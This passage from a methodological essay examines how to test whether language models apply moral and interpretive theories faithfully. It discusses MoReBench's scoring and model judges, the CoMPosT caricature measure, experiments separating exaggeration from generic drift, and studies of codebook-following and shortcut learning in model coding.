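The scale is still wrong, because this version runs from −1 to 1, while *MoReBench* states that the worst possible response gets 0 and the best gets 100. The published scores fit the 0-to-100 scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces on the general dilemmas handled about a third of the criteria correctly, which would give a negative score on the −1-to-1 scale, but its published score is 36.1. The researchers therefore seem to have counted each criterion as 1 if the model handled it correctly and 0 if not. On that basis, the answer that misses the +2 item scores 7/9, or 78 out of 100.

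| Answer about the farm | Scale from −1 to 1 | Scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the three positive criteria and avoids the error | 1 | 100 |
| Misses only the +2 criterion | 5/9 | 78 |
| Meets the three positive criteria but commits the error | 1/3 | 67 |
| Meets only the +3 criterion and avoids the error | 1/3 | 67 |
| Blank page | −1/3 | 33 |

The third and fourth answers get the same total score, although one states Nozick's theory in full and then reaches the caricature's conclusion, while the other applies the theory correctly but briefly. An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the conclusion and the main reason for it were right. The blank page gets 33 for avoiding the error. It would get about 10 under *MoReBench*'s general rubrics, where negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the weight.

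### Handing the grading to a model

A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b, graded the 14 models instead of a person, answering yes or no to whether each response met each criterion. To choose this judge, the researchers had two experts independently grade 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria, then took one expert's labels at random as the standard. They compared candidates by their macro F1 on the labels "met" and "not met". GPT-oss-120b scored 77.2 and the other human expert 74.9. GPT-5 scored slightly higher, at 77.9, but cost $156 to run on this sample, compared with less than $2 for GPT-oss-120b.

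By this measure the judge is about as good as a second expert, but the two experts may not have agreed very well. *MoReBench* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 between them and calls it excellent. But when two graders pass the same share of criteria, kappa equals twice the macro F1 minus one, which here is 2 × 0.749 − 1 = 0.50. The reported 0.75 may be the macro F1, mislabeled as kappa. A kappa of 0.50 would mean that trained people often disagreed about whether a response had made a particular point, even though the rubric writers were told to make every criterion clear and objective.

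On these figures, the judge's verdict differs from an expert's on about one criterion in five. Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but consistent leniency towards certain answers would not. The researchers also tested the judge on the general dilemmas, where criteria concern things like noticing a risk to a patient, but they didn't report how well it grades criteria that belong to a theory. A response might object to a policy because it burdens one person too heavily, which is a contractualist reason, or because its total burdens outweigh its benefits, which is a utilitarian one. A judge that confused the two would accept utilitarian reasoning as contractualist, or the reverse, and so miss the kind of mistake the test is meant to find.

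Before relying on a model judge, an evaluator should have specialists regrade a sample of the answers it has judged, using the theory's own criteria. The sample should include some answers deliberately written to caricature the theory or to apply a rival one.

### How specific should a criterion be?

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that *MoReBench*'s rubrics make models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. They analyze the general dilemmas and not the five theories, but their objections apply to rubrics of any kind.

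One objection is that many criteria are too narrow. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

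Criteria that deserve the complaint are easy to find. In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to turn back because a climber, Alex, shows signs of altitude sickness. The rubric gives two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the scenario calls Alex the most reliable climber, and a sensible answer could easily mention neither.

The rewritten rubrics may now be too easy to satisfy. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on them, compared with 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but criteria so general that almost any reasonable answer met them would produce similar scores. Scoring some deliberately poor answers would have helped distinguish these explanations.

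Specific criteria are often more useful than general ones for testing whether a model applies a theory. An answer that merely balances liberty against fairness could meet a general criterion such as "Considers how the present owners came to hold the farm". Few answers would meet the more specific "Concludes that the theory can't condemn the payment until someone has worked out what rectification requires" without using Nozick's theory. There is little need to keep criteria general to allow for other lines of argument, because the theory rules out most of them.

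Zhu and Lazar also object that the humans and the models did different tasks. The experts listed everything a good response might mention, while the models wrote responses, which have to leave things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics instead, three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of the human criteria, compared with 68% to 72% in their ordinary responses. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small, old model, covered 81%, so the comparison doesn't distinguish models very well. The objection is still a good one, and it suggests limiting a rubric to the few points that no competent specialist would omit.

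Having models write the rubrics is risky because their preferences can shape the criteria. Zhu and Lazar counted the criteria that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the humans'. The models had about twice as many unique criteria overall, but nearly six times as many about framing the dilemma in a balanced way (597 against 103). A rubric for Nozick with several such criteria would reward answers that drift from his theory towards generic balance.

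### Grading the step that experts leave out

Another kind of rubric measures how deeply an answer explains its conclusion. *Grading the Unspoken* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for quantum field theory and string theory, where published arguments often omit steps that specialists find obvious. Each of its 12 questions asks for the reasoning behind a well-known claim, and the answers are scored at five levels. The table shows, for three of the models, how many of each model's 12 answers reached each level.

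| Level | What the answer needs | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A correct claim | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | The relevant concept | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | A chain of reasoning | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | The steps that experts usually omit | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | Wider context, as a bonus | 0 | 1 | 6 |

A test that stopped at level 2 would have found almost no difference between these models. One question was why a certain theory can describe only bosons, one of the two basic kinds of particle, when a whole number in its equations is even. GPT-4.1 correctly worked out that an odd number produces a fermion, the other kind, but it didn't explain why that particle matters, which depends on how it behaves when it circles the others. Yu and colleagues gave the answer credit for its reasoning but not for the missing step.

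The stolen farm case includes a step like this. The granddaughter's family paid an honest price, so a reader may not see why an old theft affects their title. On Nozick's theory, a sale passes on a title only if the seller had one, and the thief's heirs did not. A specialist might leave this step out as obvious. A model that leaves it out may have understood it, or may only have learned to associate "theft" with "rectification". The prompt should therefore ask for every step. Otherwise, a specialist's normal answer would also fail at level 3.

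With only 12 questions, the scores are imprecise. GPT-5.2's score of seven out of 12 has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 81%. The gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at level 3 is too large for chance alone to explain, which suggests that newer models are much better at supplying omitted steps. It is unknown whether this extends to philosophy or law, since a missing step in Nozick may have several right answers instead of the one that is usual in physics.

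### Choosing the graders and hiding the source

People who designed a test have reasons to hope for a particular result and may recognise the answers. Asghari and Biały, for example, marked their own test on Rawls and Nozick. Schwitzgebel and colleagues criticise an earlier study of machine-written scientific abstracts partly because its only judges were four of its authors.

Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, separated the two roles. Thematic analysis is a method of finding patterns of meaning in material such as interviews, and it begins with attaching short labels, called codes, to passages of text. Two researchers had already coded 15 interviews about the well-being of software engineers. Two members of the team then had models code the same interviews, and four expert evaluators compared the results without knowing which codes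 came from the models. Their rubric drew on the quality criteria of Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed this version of the method. The evaluators preferred the models' codes 61% of the time.

Blind grading removes one kind of bias, but the comparison was still uneven. The researchers revised their prompt through eight versions, testing it against the human codes as they went. The qualities the final prompt asked for included clarity, relevance, specificity and potential for developing themes, all of which the rubric scored. The human coders had followed Braun and Clarke's guidelines, but they had coded the data for an earlier study and hadn't tuned their work to this one.

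The prompt may also explain why the evaluators found that the models missed latent meanings, the ones beneath the surface of what people said. The prompt specified semantic codes, which record surface meaning, while the rubric gave marks for a balance of surface and latent meaning. A test of a theory would have the same problem if the prompt covered only Nozick's principles of acquisition and transfer, but the model lost marks for ignoring rectification. The prompt and the rubric should use the same version of the theory, and the prompt shouldn't list the points that earn marks.

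Graders also need expertise in the particular theory being tested. *MoReBench* recruited moral philosophers in general, mostly from Western countries, and someone who teaches ethics may know Gauthier only from a textbook. A second expert reviewed every rubric and could change it, which probably removed some mistakes. But the reviewer started from an existing rubric, so the review can't show whether two specialists working independently would have chosen the same criteria. Having two specialists write separate rubrics for a few of the cases would test this with little extra work.

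Blind grading works only if the answers don't reveal their source. Replacing quotation marks was enough to disguise GPT-3's short paragraphs, but current models often use headings, bullet points and bold type, which graders soon learn to recognise. The simplest remedy is to ask both people and models for plain prose. If an editor converts the answers afterwards, someone should check that the editor kept the qualifications, because caricatures leave them out.

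### Length

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion. *MoReBench* found that a smaller model outscored the largest one in several model families, and suggests this was because the smaller models wrote out more of their reasoning. To correct for length, it also reports the ordinary score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the model's average answer length in characters.

This correction is much too strong. On the final answers for the five theories, Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ordinary score of the 14 models, at 64.2, but the highest corrected score, at 25.0, because its answers averaged only 2,563 characters. GPT-5 had the highest ordinary score, 79.1, but its answers averaged 4,200 characters, so the correction reduced its score to 18.8. An answer twice as long must earn twice as many points to keep the same corrected score, which is impossible if the shorter answer already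 earned more than half of the available points. On the general dilemmas, a model that always replied "It depends." would earn about 10 points for avoiding errors, which the correction would raise to nearly 900.

A word limit avoids the problem. *MoReBench* asked for 480 to 520 words when it generated answers for testing its judges. A limit makes the model choose what to include, but specialists writing under the same limit would have to do the same.

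### A human baseline

A model's score on a rubric means little until people have tried the same task. Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether the models' scores on *MoReBench* are better or worse than a person's would be.

*MoReBench* contains something close to a human baseline. To test the rubrics, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the general dilemmas. Their best arguments averaged 0.53, and the best arguments for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that the rubrics don't favour one side of a dilemma. The paper doesn't make clear which scale these figures use. If it is the same scale as the published scores, the experts got about 54 out of 100, well below the models' average of 72 for final answers on the general dilemmas. If the figures come from the formula as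 printed, which runs from −1 to 1, they correspond to about 77 out of 100, and the experts did slightly better than the models.

The experts also wrote weaker arguments, imitating a middle-school pupil and a college student. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics could separate bad reasoning from good but did not reliably separate medium from high quality. An expert's imitation is a poor substitute for a student's own argument, because the expert knows which considerations to leave out.

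A proper baseline needs actual non-specialists, such as graduate students in other subjects. They would get the same cases, definition of the theory and word limit as the model. Specialists who had no part in writing the rubric would also answer the cases, and the graders would see all the answers shuffled together.

Suppose the specialists average 80, the non-specialists 60 and the model 70. The model's score is halfway between those of people who have read a paragraph about the theory and people who have studied it. If the specialists instead averaged 62, the rubric would hardly distinguish expertise from careful reading, and the model's 70 might come from something specialists don't bother to do, such as mentioning every consideration in the case.

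## Measuring exaggeration and drift toward generic reasoning

A caricature exaggerates the differences between a theory and its rivals, while generic drift understates them. A rubric score of 70 doesn't show which error a model made, but an evaluator can look for both in one experiment by counting how often the model gives different answers for two rival theories.

### Separating two theories

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model 100 yes-or-no cases under three prompts: a plain prompt, one that names framework A, and one that names its rival B. Specialists say that A and B lead to different answers on 40 of the cases. If the model's answers under A and B differ on only 12 cases, it has missed at least 28 real differences, which suggests drift toward generic reasoning. If they differ on 70, at least 30 of those differences are false, which suggests exaggeration.

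If every owner acquired the farm honestly, Nozick's theory condemns the tax and Rawls's probably permits it. A model whose answers permit the tax under both theories has drifted toward generic reasoning. If the farm was stolen, neither theory condemns the tax on present knowledge, so a model whose answers condemn it under Nozick's theory and permit it under Rawls's has exaggerated the difference by separating the theories where specialists wouldn't.

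Totals can mislead, especially when they come close to the experts' own figure.

| Model | Separates A and B where experts do (40 cases) | Separates them where experts don't (60 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Exaggerating | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Accurate | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Separates 40 cases at random | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Gives A's answers for B, and B's for A | 40 | 0 | 40 |

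The last three models match the experts' total, but only one applies the theories correctly. The evaluator can identify the random model by splitting the total into the two kinds of case, but has to compare each answer with the answer key to identify the model that swapped the theories.

A high total doesn't prove caricature either, because a model that confused A with some third theory would also separate A from B in the wrong places. The evaluator can check whether the false separations match the caricature answers worked out in advance. Similarly, a wrong answer under A is evidence of drift only if the model also gave that answer to the plain prompt, which names no theory.

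Random variation also produces separations. If each answer has a 10% chance of flipping, two runs of the same prompt will differ on about 18 cases in 100 (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), more than the drifting model's 12. The evaluator should therefore run prompt A twice and count how often the two runs differ.

Yes-or-no answers also hide differences of degree. Suppose specialists rate how strongly Nozick's theory condemns a particular tax, from 0 to 100, and average 70, while the model's plain answer is 30. The distance the model moves, as a share of the distance it should move, is

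(theory answer − plain answer) / (expert answer − plain answer)

If the plain answer is 30 and the expert answer is 70, a theory answer of 50 gives (50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5, which is drift. An answer of 90 gives 1.5, which is exaggeration in Perkins's sense, because the true value lies between the norm and the model's version. The ratio is unstable when the expert and plain answers are close, so it suits only cases where they differ clearly. It also shouldn't be averaged across cases without checking the spread, because a model that scores 0.5 on half the cases and 1.5 on the rest averages 1, the same as a model that always matches the expert.

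### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Cheng and colleagues needed a method that worked on free text and didn't depend on expert answers. Their three-step method, CoMPosT, published in 2023, is named after the four things that define a simulation: context, model, persona and topic.

1. **Collect the defaults.** GPT-4 writes 100 comments by the persona on the topic, such as a conservative on health. It also writes 100 by an unspecified "person" on that topic, and 100 by the persona with no topic given.
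2. **Measure individuation.** Software turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then learns to tell the persona's comments on the topic from the unspecified person's, using 80% of the texts. Its accuracy on the other 20% is the individuation score, where 0.5 is guessing. If the classifier can't tell them apart, the persona's comments aren't a caricature and the method stops.
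3. **Measure exaggeration.** The researchers find the words that distinguish the persona's comments without a topic from the person's comments on the topic. The average embeddings of these two sets of words define an axis running from the topic to the persona. The exaggeration score is the position of the persona's comments on the topic along that axis.

To put the scores on a common scale, they take each set's average cosine similarity to the axis, a measure of how closely two directions match. If *c* is that similarity, the score is

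(*c* for persona on topic − *c* for person on topic) / (*c* for persona alone − *c* for person on topic)

For example, if the similarities were 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the score would be (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. A score near 0 means the persona writes about health much as anyone would, and a score near 1 means the comment reads as if the persona had not been asked about health.

The researchers tested 15 personas in two settings, an online forum and an interview. Individuation was too easy a test to rank the personas, because the classifier's average accuracy in the interviews was above 0.95 for all of them. Exaggeration varied more. In the forum it was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and the interview results were similar. It was also higher for broad topics than for specific ones, and for uncontroversial topics than for controversial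 ones. When the researchers wrote health topics at five levels of detail, exaggeration fell as the detail increased.

A low score doesn't mean a simulation is free of stereotypes. The simulated women scored low, yet when GPT-4 had no topic to follow, one of them praised a new vacuum cleaner for making cleaning easier. Cheng and colleagues warn that their measure covers only one way a simulation can fail.

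More fundamentally, CoMPosT doesn't compare simulations with what real people in the group would write. Perkins's definition compares a drawing with both a norm and the subject's true measurements, but CoMPosT has only the norm. If conservatives really did write about health in a distinctive way, an accurate simulation could score high. A high score is better read as a warning sign that the text reflects the persona at the expense of the topic.

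### Adapting the method to theories

The three sets of text have obvious counterparts when a model applies a theory, but an evaluator would need to add a fourth.

| Text | For a persona | For a theory |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A conservative on health | Nozick's theory applied to the stolen farm |
| Topic default | A person on health | The plain prompt about the farm |
| Persona default | A conservative, no topic given | A summary of Nozick's theory, no case given |
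| True measurement | Missing | Specialists' answers about the farm |

The fourth set, the specialists' answers, makes the model's score easier to interpret, because even a good application of Nozick's theory has to use some of its concepts and will score above 0. If the specialists' answers score 0.5 and the model's score 0.8, the model is reciting the theory more than the specialists do and probably making less use of the facts about the farm.

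The classifier in the second step also needs a harder task, because it can easily tell a Nozickian answer from a plain one if only the Nozickian answer contains the word "entitlement". Having it tell the Nozick answers from the Rawls answers, with both names removed, would show whether the model distinguishes the two theories.

Even with these changes, the CoMPosT score depends on an answer's language, not its conclusion. An answer that used Nozick's vocabulary but balanced liberty against fairness could score high, even though its fault is drift toward generic reasoning. The evaluator should therefore record the verdict separately and use the score only to find answers that recite the theory and neglect the case.

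The finding about specific topics is easy to test on theories. The question "Is taxation just?" may lead a model to repeat what Nozick is known for, while a question that includes the theft, the sale and the present owner gives it facts to apply his theory to. This is a prediction, because Cheng and colleagues tested only personas.

### Characters who can't decide

Later work on simulated people found both exaggeration and flattening. Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers gave less varied answers than the real ones, but the models also exaggerated some differences between specialisms. Measuring only the spread of answers would have missed the exaggeration.

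*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) looked at qualifications more directly. It used 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people, each paired with descriptions of 11 characters who hold different values. The model had to say whether a character would find an action acceptable by answering yes, no or ambiguous. In one dilemma, a bank employee can debit a customer's account without consent or let a colleague lose her job. If the character cares equally about consent and the colleague's job, the correct answer is "ambiguous".

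Models did badly on these evenly divided characters. GPT-5 was right 24% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 51%, and the best of the 14 models, a large Mistral model, 63%. When a character saw both sides but gave one priority, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time. Two people with no knowledge of the research scored 93% across all character types, so the task is clear enough for people to do well.

The models also seemed to struggle when characters changed their minds. When a character began with a firm preference and ended up divided, accuracy was on average 43 points lower on the character's current view than on the previous one. But the correct current answer was again "ambiguous", so much of the drop may come from the models' tendency to avoid that answer. When a character considered a challenge and kept their original view, GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 4 points.

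These were fictional people, not theories, but the same error would caricature a theory too. A model that makes an evenly divided character take a side might also answer yes or no about the stolen farm, when the faithful answer is "not on present knowledge". A test should therefore offer "the theory doesn't settle this" as an answer.

### The answer models drift towards

Evaluators can recognise drift more easily if they know a model's usual answers. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other models about their moral views. All eight ranked care and fairness highest among the five moral foundations and purity last. They also agreed that a man may steal an overpriced drug to save his wife.

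The models did not consistently follow any one theory. Seven of the eight would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and the other declined to choose. Six refused to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although the numbers were the same, and only Gemini would push him. Neuman and colleagues call the pattern "constrained pluralism", in which models consider many principles but harm prevention and fairness usually limit the others.

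The lever case of the trolley problem is a poor test of whether a model can apply act utilitarianism, because the theory and the model's default answer agree. The footbridge case is a better test because, as usually described, it gives a utilitarian reason to push, and most of these models would by default say not to. For moral foundations theory, comparing a model's labels with specialists' labels would show whether it overstates the parts about harm and fairness in a speech about loyalty and tradition.

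A model's default also depends on how the question is asked. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. A model judge sorted the models' reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Models gave mostly deontological reasons when they reasoned before deciding, but mostly consequentialist ones when they decided first and explained afterwards.

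The plain and theory prompts in the separation experiment have to specify the same answer format. If the plain prompt specifies a verdict followed by an explanation, and the Kantian prompt specifies reasoning first, the order alone could cause a shift towards duties.

Samway and colleagues also report that more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when the groups were equal. Part of this contrast comes from the design, since nobody can argue for saving the larger group when the groups are the same size. The classification of some reasons is also debatable. "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological, but a consequentialist could give that reason if vulnerable people had more to lose.

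Lee and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (*r* = −0.243) between how much a model preferred a value and how far a prompt could steer it towards that value. This is the opposite of what one might expect if strong defaults made a model harder to steer towards other values. One likely reason is that a model that already favours a value has little room to move further towards it. They also found that models were generally easier to steer when the question concerned a third party, which is a reason to ask "What does Nozick's theory imply?" instead of "You are Nozick. What do you think?"

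### When the model keeps its own concept

Literary theory can be used to test for drift in how a model uses a concept, rather than in the verdict it reaches. Focalization, a term from the French theorist Gérard Genette, describes how a story limits what readers learn. In internal focalization, readers learn what one character knows. In external focalization, they learn only what an observer could see. In zero focalization, the narrator knows everything.

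In *Says Who?*, Hicke, Bizzoni and colleagues (2025) had three people label 256 paragraphs from Stephen King's novels by mode of focalization and settle their disagreements. GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 84.8% with a prompt that defined the three modes, and between 79.8% and 84.5% with five other versions of the prompt. The best of those five contained the least explanation, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4o may already have understood focalization from its training.

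They conclude that the model wasn't particularly sensitive to the prompt, but the individual labels changed more than the scores did. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, like kappa, but can handle several raters. It was 0.94 across three runs of one prompt and 0.74 across the six prompts. If about 60% of paragraphs are internal, 35% external and 5% zero, as in a typical King novel in the study, those figures mean that two runs disagreed on about 3% of paragraphs and two prompts on about 13%. Rewording the prompt therefore changed labels that rerunning it would not have, even though the total score stayed almost the same.

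The overall score also gives little weight to zero focalization, which is rare in King's novels and on which GPT-4o's F1 was only 36%. Giving each mode equal weight lowers the model's F1 to about 70%. Newer models may do better. *FocalLens* (2026) reports an equally weighted F1 of 83% for GPT-5.6 prompted with examples, though that study used different books and a more detailed labelling scheme.

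All six King prompts concerned the same standard concept, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would have accepted a different one. Pichler and Pagel tested that in *Investigating Conceptual Plasticity* (2025), giving models more and more information about a revised theory of focalization. The models kept the concept they already had. The summary in their 2026 paper gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but this is the right design for detecting drift. A user who explains an unusual reading of a theory needs the model to follow that reading instead of the textbook one.

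Models can also use a technical term in its everyday sense. The folklorist Vladimir Propp analysed folktales by their functions, actions that move the plot along, such as a villain harming someone. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), models in a 2024 experiment by Gervás and Méndez could describe Propp's framework in general terms, but when they applied it to stories, they confused functions with character types and left out important functions.

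### Hiding the name and changing the definition

Political scientists have developed a control that also works for theories. They classify texts using codebooks, which define each category in detail, and different codebooks can define the same word differently. For example, one counts rallies in support of a person or policy as "protest", and another excludes them. A model tested on both codebooks will get one of them wrong if it relies on the ordinary meaning of "protest".

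In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) replaced the category names with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1", so that models could rely only on the definitions. In another test, they attached the real names to the wrong definitions. The two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did worse in both tests. In one comparison, Mistral did better with only the names than with both names and definitions. It also suggested a welfare label for a sentence about education spending, although the codebook's definition of welfare excluded education.

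Newer open models have the same difficulty. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested four of them on descriptions of political events. Adding definitions, examples and rules for hard cases raised the average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633, so the models used the guidance. But they scored low when category names were paired with different definitions. The guidance may have helped more here than in the King study because the event categories were less familiar than focalization.

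Familiarity can also make an altered definition harder to follow. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave models new values for well-known physical constants and units. The models often used the memorised values instead, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. A better model therefore won't necessarily be better at ignoring what it learned about Nozick in training.

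An evaluator could hide Nozick's name by presenting his three principles as "Theory K". If the model condemns the tax on the stolen farm when applying "Nozick" but not when applying "Theory K", the name is probably triggering the caricature. Pichler and Pagel's three theory prompts for Lewis all named him, and versions without his name would have been easy to add. A model may still recognise the principles, so the evaluator should ask it afterwards whose theory it was.

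The altered definition takes more planning. Suppose the prompt adds to Nozick's theory the false rule that claims based on theft expire after 50 years, which makes the present owner's title good. The evaluator asks whether taxing a farm to pay poor families is unjust if the farm was acquired honestly, if it was stolen in 1890, and if it was stolen in 1990. In the two theft cases, the tax money goes to the victims or their descendants.

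| Is the tax unjust? | Altered theory | Nozick's actual theory | Caricature | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft in 1890 | Yes | Not on present knowledge | Yes | No |
| Theft in 1990 | Not on present knowledge | Not on present knowledge | Yes | No |

Each column has a different pattern, so three answers are enough to suggest what the model relies on. Several sets of farms would protect against lucky guesses. A model that fails may still apply the real theory well, since following a false version also requires it to ignore what it learned about the real one.

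Halterman and Keith used a simpler variation to test whether models noticed exceptions. They wrote a rule that a category didn't apply if the document mentioned an elephant, and a sentence about elephants to add to the document. They tested all four combinations of including or omitting the rule and the sentence, because the model should change its answer only when both are present. Both models did poorly. A similar test for Nozick could add the exception that his theory doesn't apply to land bought at auction, and have half the buyers buy their land that way.

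### Removing the jargon

A generic answer that uses a theory's vocabulary can look faithful to both software and specialist graders. To control for this, an editor can replace the theory's terms with ordinary words before grading. For Nozick's theory, the editor would change "rectification" to "putting right a past wrong" and remove the names of Nozick and his book. Graders then judge which of several theories the answer applies.

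Suppose graders choosing between Nozick and Rawls identify the theory in 95% of a model's original answers and 55% of the edited ones. Guessing would give 50%, so nearly all of the apparent difference between the theories was in the vocabulary. Some distinctions are hard to express without technical terms, so specialists' answers need the same editing for comparison. If graders identify the theory in 90% of the specialists' edited answers, the editing doesn't explain the model's 55%.

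The editor shouldn't know what the study expects to find, and someone else should check that the edits kept every qualification. Researchers could also run CoMPosT's individuation step on the edited texts. If a classifier could still tell Nozick from Rawls, it would be using something other than their terminology, though that might be tone rather than reasoning.

### Late in a long conversation

Most of the tests described so far use a single question and answer, whereas a user may explain a theory once and then discuss a dozen cases. Cheng and colleagues studied only single replies, but they suggest that CoMPosT could score a longer exchange as a whole or in parts. For theories, the evaluator can ask about the same case at different points:

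- in a new conversation, straight after explaining the theory;
- after 20 exchanges on unrelated subjects, with the theory explained only at the start;
- after the same 20 exchanges, with the theory explained again just before the case.

If the second answer is more generic than the first but the third is as good as the first, the model had probably stopped using the earlier explanation, and users can fix this by repeating it. If the third is also generic, the long conversation itself may be affecting the answer.

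The content of the conversation matters as well as its length. A user who keeps asking whether Nozick's view is too harsh may push the model towards a compromise. In the study by Neuman and colleagues, models usually defended the side they had chosen in a dilemma when challenged, but they were defending their own answers rather than a theory's. Conversations can also produce exaggeration, because a model may repeat an early caricature to stay consistent. Scoring each answer on the drift-to-exaggeration ratio would show the direction of any change.

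### What causes the two faults?

Prompt length is the easiest of the likely causes to test, and the evidence is against it as a general explanation. In Pichler and Pagel's study, the longer theory prompts did worse on average than plain prompts. But in He's study longer guidance raised scores, and Halterman and Keith found that removing parts of a codebook mostly lowered them. The position of information seems to matter more. When He reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing the prompt's length or content, 21.2% of predictions changed on a set of 312 examples. An evaluator can separate the effect of length from that of theory by adding irrelevant text to the plain prompt until it is as long as the theory prompt.

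Training data is a more plausible cause. The memorised constants and the focalization results both suggest that models fall back on what they learned in training. But none of these studies changed the original training data, so they can't show whether models caricature theories because they were trained on too many caricatures. Halterman and Keith did fine-tune their models on hand-labelled texts. Mistral's F1 on a codebook about violence in Pakistan rose from 0.53 to 0.82, but it had about 21,000 training examples. Few theories have even a hundred cases labelled by specialists, and a model trained this way might learn the labellers' habits without following the definitions more closely.

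Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly, could explain the cautious, balanced tone of generic answers. Neuman and colleagues think it a plausible source of the models' caution and concern about harm, but note that nobody outside the companies that train the models can separate its effects from those of the original training data. Samway and colleagues found that smaller models gave more consequentialist reasons, and suggest that these models may have had less safety training. Smaller models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

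Open models allow a better test because some developers release versions from before and after preference training. Samway and colleagues included models from both stages in their study of trolley dilemmas. Running the separation experiment on such a pair would show whether the model distinguishes Nozick from Rawls in fewer cases after preference training, and whether specialists say the theories differ in the cases where it stops distinguishing them.

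## Checking whether a correct answer came from the theory

A model can give the expected answers, without exaggeration or drift, and still not be using the theory. Its answers would then stay right only while new cases resembled the test cases. The researchers who have studied this problem most closely use models for coding, which means labelling the theoretical concepts expressed in texts such as speeches or interviews. Coding is simpler than working out what Nozick's theory implies about a tax, so it is easier to see where a correct label came from.

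### Two texts about a burned child

In moral foundations theory, the care foundation covers concern for the suffering of others. A hospital note might read, "Girl, 8, admitted with burns to both hands. Reports severe pain. Dressings changed at 14:00." A letter to a newspaper might read, "An eight-year-old burned both hands in that factory, and the owners sent her back to work. How could anyone treat a child like this?" The letter expresses care because its writer condemns what happened to the girl. The note records an injury without moral judgment, so a specialist wouldn't label it as care.

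A coder that labelled every text mentioning pain or injury as care would get the letter right and the note wrong, but it could still agree closely with experts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 letters to a newspaper mention pain or injury, and that experts label 90 of those as care and none of the others. The coder labels all 100 as care, so its precision is 0.90, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.95. It scores well without checking whether a writer takes a moral stance, because in this newspaper writers who mention pain or injury nearly always take one.

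*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) collects evidence that language models take shortcuts like this. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues trained models, including the early language model BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that share most of their words usually do follow from each other, so the researchers wrote test pairs that shared words but didn't. For example, "The judge thanked the witness" doesn't imply "The witness thanked the judge". The models scored below 10% on these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 97% for expert annotators. In another experiment, Min and colleagues gave random labels to the worked examples in a prompt, and performance fell by at most 5% across twelve model configurations. The examples had apparently helped the models identify a task they could already do instead of teaching them a rule.

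Both experiments used simple language tasks and models that are now old. As Pita accepts, they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it operates when a model codes a theoretical concept.

### Errors that follow the speaker

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) studied a harder coding task in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*. Their data were 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews by hand. The researchers compared three language models with the sociologists on 19 codes, and also tested small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels.

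ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, was the best of the language models, with an average F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.54 for the small classifiers. Its 91% accuracy sounds much better only because most codes are rare. It also applied most codes too often, by varying amounts. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, whereas ChatGPT found them about three times as often.

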